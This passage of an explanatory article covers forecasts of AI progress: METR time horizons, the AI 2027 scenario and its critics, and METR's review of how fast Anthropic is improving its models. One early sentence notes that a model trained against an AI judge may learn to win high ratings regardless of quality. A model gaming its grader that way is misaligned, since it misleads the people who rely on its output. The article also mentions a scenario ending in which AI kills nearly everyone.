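A trend in test scores can therefore weaken at each step from scores to finished jobs, from finished jobs to released products, and from released products to products people use. A forecaster who uses the test-score trend to predict what people will use assumes that it does not weaken at any of these steps.

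### Why checkable work improves first

Reinforcement learning is a reason to expect uneven progress. A model attempts a problem many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. For a programming exercise, the scorer can be a set of tests that runs in seconds, so the model can learn from a huge number of attempts.

Choosing a research direction is different because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and even then a good choice can fail through bad luck. Developers can ask people to judge the attempts instead, but people are slow and expensive. They can also use another AI model as the judge, but then the model in training may learn to produce answers that the judge rates highly, whether or not they are good.

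Benchmarks tend to test the same kind of work, because their designers also need quick and objective marking. Tasks that are easy to test are therefore often easy to train on, so test scores will tend to improve faster than performance across all work. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own finding that progress sped up in 2024.

Models may still improve at open-ended work, because skills they learn from programming exercises, such as checking their own work or trying a second approach, can help with other tasks. But a forecaster needs separate measurements to know how much these skills help.

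### Designing tests and judging arguments

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that call for judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models still showed signs of improvement at evaluation design. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR, or the two results would conflict. These labels only rank the models, so nobody can fit an exponential to them or use them to predict when a model will produce a design that METR wants to use. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends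 on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

The models may also have produced few useful designs partly because they lacked background. METR's staff, who scored the designs, know what their organisation needs and which ideas it has already tried, and a model knows much less of this. A newly hired researcher might produce few useful designs for the same reason. To tell poor judgement from missing background, METR would need to have outsiders attempt the same task, then have staff score all the designs without knowing which came from models.

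### Checkable but open-ended

Test tasks differ from real work in more ways than being marked automatically. METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check the result with a clock, but contestants have to think of their own improvements. They had made 82 since May 2024, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

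The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of further progress by people and by AI. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% increase in speed, including time spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. A model's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the model and people would achieve the same improvement. The model is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

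The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The models also started from a program that people had already spent two years improving, so few easy gains were left. Still, the agents fell behind on a task with a perfectly objective score, which suggests that both a lack of good ideas and a lack of feedback limited them.

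In OpenAI's figures for August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication jobs and 58% of analytical ones, according to TechRadar, but only 43% of jobs that involved building research infrastructure. These rates don't follow a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work either, because a program can test infrastructure code much more easily than it can judge a written summary. The infrastructure jobs may have been longer, or researchers may accept an imperfect summary more readily than code that doesn't run. Forecasting when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work therefore requires results for that kind of work, from jobs of similar length judged by the same standard of success.

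## AI 2027 and growth that speeds itself up

If AI becomes good at AI research, each model could help people build the next one faster, and extrapolating from past progress would then give forecasts that are too slow. The best-known forecast based on this idea is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean.

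In 2025, AI improved more slowly than the scenario predicted. But evidence from inside one company now suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development, though outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

### What the scenario predicted

AI 2027 tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of its best engineers, but faster, and is cheap enough to run as many copies. These copies speed up research, which produces better AI researchers, and by the end of the year AI is far better than people at every mental task. In one of the story's two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, its developers slow down and keep control.

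In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, knowing that each added detail made it less likely to come true. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The authors later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities.

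AI 2027 started its forecast from METR's chart, on which the doubling time had shortened to about four months since 2024. It projected that if this speed-up continued, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years by March 2027. A later version of its model set the threshold for automated coding at tasks that would take a person 125 years. Nobody has tasks that long to test AI on, so any forecast of this kind has to assume a version of METR's task list with much longer tasks.

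### How shrinking doublings set the date

The model behind the scenario allowed for doublings that get shorter, each taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the time for n doublings is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

The total stays below 40 months however large n becomes. The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. A year in the table means 2,000 working hours.

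| Horizon needed | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 9.4 | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| One year | 13.0 | June 2029 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | July 2030 | November 2027 |
| 125 years | 19.9 | October 2031 | January 2028 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | June 2028 |

Going from a one-year horizon to a 125-year one takes 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but five months if it keeps shrinking. The forecaster's choice of threshold therefore hardly matters when doubling times shrink.

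The starting point has little effect on the forecast when doubling times shrink. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds, a sixtieth of the real figure. AI would then reach a horizon of 125 years only about two months later, compared with two years later if doubling times were constant. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on assumptions other than how capable AI is today.

That result comes mostly from assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite in October 2031, and at 15%, in May 2027. METR's data aren't enough to tell which rate is right, or whether doubling times are shrinking at all, as the rival fits showed.

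### titotal's critique and the reply

The most thorough criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal. Much of it concerns this curve, for which he found no adequate justification. Lifland released a revised model on 8 June 2025, after titotal had written most of the article. In titotal's view, the revision addressed some of his objections but left most unresolved.

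The superexponential curve was only part of the forecast, and Lifland had originally given it a 45% chance, before counting any extra speed from AI doing AI research. AI 2027 supported it by arguing that a system able to do anything a person can do would have no maximum task length. If such a system is possible, horizons must become unlimited at some finite level of ability, and steady doubling would never get them there. Going from one-year projects to two-year ones also probably takes less new learning than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour ones. Cotra's point about dividing long projects leads to the same conclusion.

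These are good reasons to think that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, but weaker reasons to expect this to start now, and none of them establishes the 10% figure. They concern how ability translates into task length, so they don't imply that ability itself will grow faster. A forecaster who projects superexponential horizons for this reason should therefore check that the threshold for automated coding still makes sense. If long tasks are unexpectedly easy for AI, completing one is weaker evidence that AI can replace a team of engineers.

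The shape fits the past fairly well. If we extend the curve backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of an hour, it puts GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon about 22 months earlier, close to the actual gap of 23 months. It puts GPT-2's two-second horizon 85 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the actual gap was about 72. This is only an in-sample check, and other curves pass it too.

Lifland also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that it lets readers see where an estimate comes from and lets others criticise it or build on it. titotal's article is a good example, since he could examine and test the code. But a simulation with many inputs can easily look like stronger evidence than the judgement behind its most important input.

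### How the forecast has done

When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio had continued, the superhuman coder would have arrived in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and the events of December 2027 would have happened around May 2029.

Horizons have come closer to the forecast. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 24 hours if horizons double every four months, and 56 hours if each doubling takes less time than the last. The match is worse for 80% horizons, which the scenario used. The curve with shrinking doubling times predicts about 2 hours 15 minutes for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly 70 minutes. Naam found that the scenario was much further off for real work inside OpenAI.

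The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the group had released a new model, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its mid-2026 update moved the dates only slightly earlier, but the method now also used evidence about AI companies' revenue and about uplift, the amount by which AI increases researchers' output. The group moved its dates earlier again in November, after METR reported on Anthropic.

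A median that moves by more than a year in three months suggests the method is very sensitive to new results. The changes may still be reasonable, because unusually strong models came out in early 2026.

### Looking for feedback inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR look for the feedback directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

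METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers found that it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all the evidence they had seen, most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

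Few people had expected such a large acceleration. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration was surprising because easy discoveries tend to run out and past progress depended heavily on growing compute. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, so the change had to have another cause.

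The estimate had been rising for weeks. According to Zvi, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included new models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

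Anyone looking only at public models could instead argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old pace. In the spring, Anthropic's own trend line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gave several possible reasons for the jump. A single model's result could be noise, or Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors. The company might also have made an unusually large increase in training compute, achieving progress that would otherwise have come later. Models might be learning general skills for long tasks, or AI might be making researchers much more productive, though Todd doubted this last explanation at the time.

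METR's later evidence makes two of these less likely, because several strong models followed and growth in training compute did not speed up, but it doesn't rule out catching up. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others are. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across all the versions of the analysis that METR tried.

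The public index also shows no new break in its trend. Its best score in September 2026 was within a point of the straight line that began in 2024. Unreleased models could be further ahead, but outsiders would need comparable internal results from the other companies as well to show that.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that wasn't already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including details of algorithmic progress and possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

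Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing what caused the speed-up would help others go faster. The reason is plausible, and it also suits the company commercially.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's concern that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

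The episode shows how much information readers can lose when a company chooses what to publish. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

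The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of progress as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

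METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would have added 0.8 units and other causes 0.2, so without AI's contribution the company would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Its previous review, METR (2026), had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small survey with vague questions, and METR's randomised trial had shown that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

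The gap between 12 and 2 may have ordinary explanations. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take about half as long. Staff may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, or counting work they wouldn't have done without it.

Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, tried to estimate the effect from code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using several standard economic models, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's useful output. This assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, which is doubtful when agents write so much of it. Kwa presented the result as his own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with it.

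*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was lower. It put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress would be smaller. If that estimate was right, either AI's contribution grew very quickly during the rest of the year or METR's 80% is too high.

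People still direct the work. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, though researchers told METR they saw early signs of such contributions.

Zvi reads the result as several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. That comparison requires a conversion, because METR's figure covers all progress on benchmarks and the scenario's multipliers apply only to progress in algorithms. If algorithms and compute each normally supply half of the progress, and compute continues at its old pace, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. In the scenario, AI triples it in January 2027, so Zvi's reading is about right if the even split holds and AI caused the whole speed-up. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, its multiplier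 on algorithmic progress is about 2.6.

### When would the loop sustain itself?

In AI 2027's scenario, each doubling of capability has to take less time than the one before. A company could double its pace without meeting that condition. If its doubling time drops from four months to two and then stays there, growth is faster but still exponential.

Whether they do depends on two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up research, but each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 50% more research than the one before. If each doubling also makes research 25% faster, each will take 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2 times as long as the last, until progress becomes very slow. If it makes research 67% faster, each doubling will take 10% less time than the last, as in the scenario. In the first case, AI still speeds up research, but the company has to keep adding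 chips and people to maintain its pace.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. METR's later report doesn't contradict this, because it measured how much Anthropic had sped up, while whether the loop sustains itself depends on what happens after each further improvement. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, but comparing one year with the period before it can't show whether growth will keep accelerating. When Epoch AI compared curves, a hyperbolic curve did worse than two straight lines on the measures that had sped up.

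In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the speed-up may also be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and so might not extend to less well-defined work. But METR also found that the index had sometimes understated AI's growing effects in the real world, so there could be an error in the other direction too.

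### What could slow growth

Compute is the easiest limit to measure. Training budgets can't keep multiplying for long without reaching the size of national economies. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, estimates how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. In their model, spending on compute also pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

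If compute growth slowed from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold, which halves its exponential growth rate, the doubling time of horizons would double. Starting from 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-month horizon after 15 months instead of seven, and a ten-year horizon after about 65 months instead of 32. More distant milestones would be delayed longer. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, Whitfill and colleagues found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would come seven years later than under a simple extrapolation.

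Their model assumes that better software alone can't keep producing better software, which is the feedback AI 2027 describes. METR's finding is evidence against that assumption, since Anthropic apparently sped up without faster growth in training compute. But the finding covers only one company over one year, and compute for experiments may have grown faster even though training compute did not.

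Cost could delay the use of AI even if capability kept growing. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that some models' hourly costs are already close to those of people. If AI costs 100 times as much as a person when it first becomes able to do a task, and the price of that level of ability falls by 90% a year, the costs will be equal after two years. A company might pay the higher price for its most important research, so cost limits automation across the economy more than it limits the first steps of a feedback loop.

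Longer tasks are also harder to learn from. With reinforcement learning, a model can attempt a one-minute exercise thousands of times before a month-long project produces one result. Somebody also has to design such projects and decide what counts as success. One of the AI Futures Project's modellers therefore adds time to their final forecast to account for a shortage of data. Developers can partly get around this by breaking projects into shorter steps or training models on skills that carry over to longer tasks.

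Experiments take time too. Suppose researchers spend 40% of a project waiting for training runs. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only two and a half times as fast. AI could raise this limit by choosing better experiments or making the runs more efficient, but that takes the kind of judgement METR tested in evaluation design, and models did poorly on that test.

METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Whether they will slow progress is one of the most important questions for anyone extrapolating the speed-up, but the redactions cover much of the evidence.

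### Why other experts give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects general AI much later than the AI Futures Project expects an automated coder. In an April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

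The panel answered months before METR's report, and its experts have underestimated progress on several benchmarks. But much of the difference in dates comes from what each group is forecasting. The panel's general AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those whose results nobody can check quickly. An automated coder only has to be worth more to one AI company than all its human software engineers. The AI Futures Project's 2028 and the panel's 2050 could therefore both be right, unless automated coding leads to the rapid feedback that the scenario describes.
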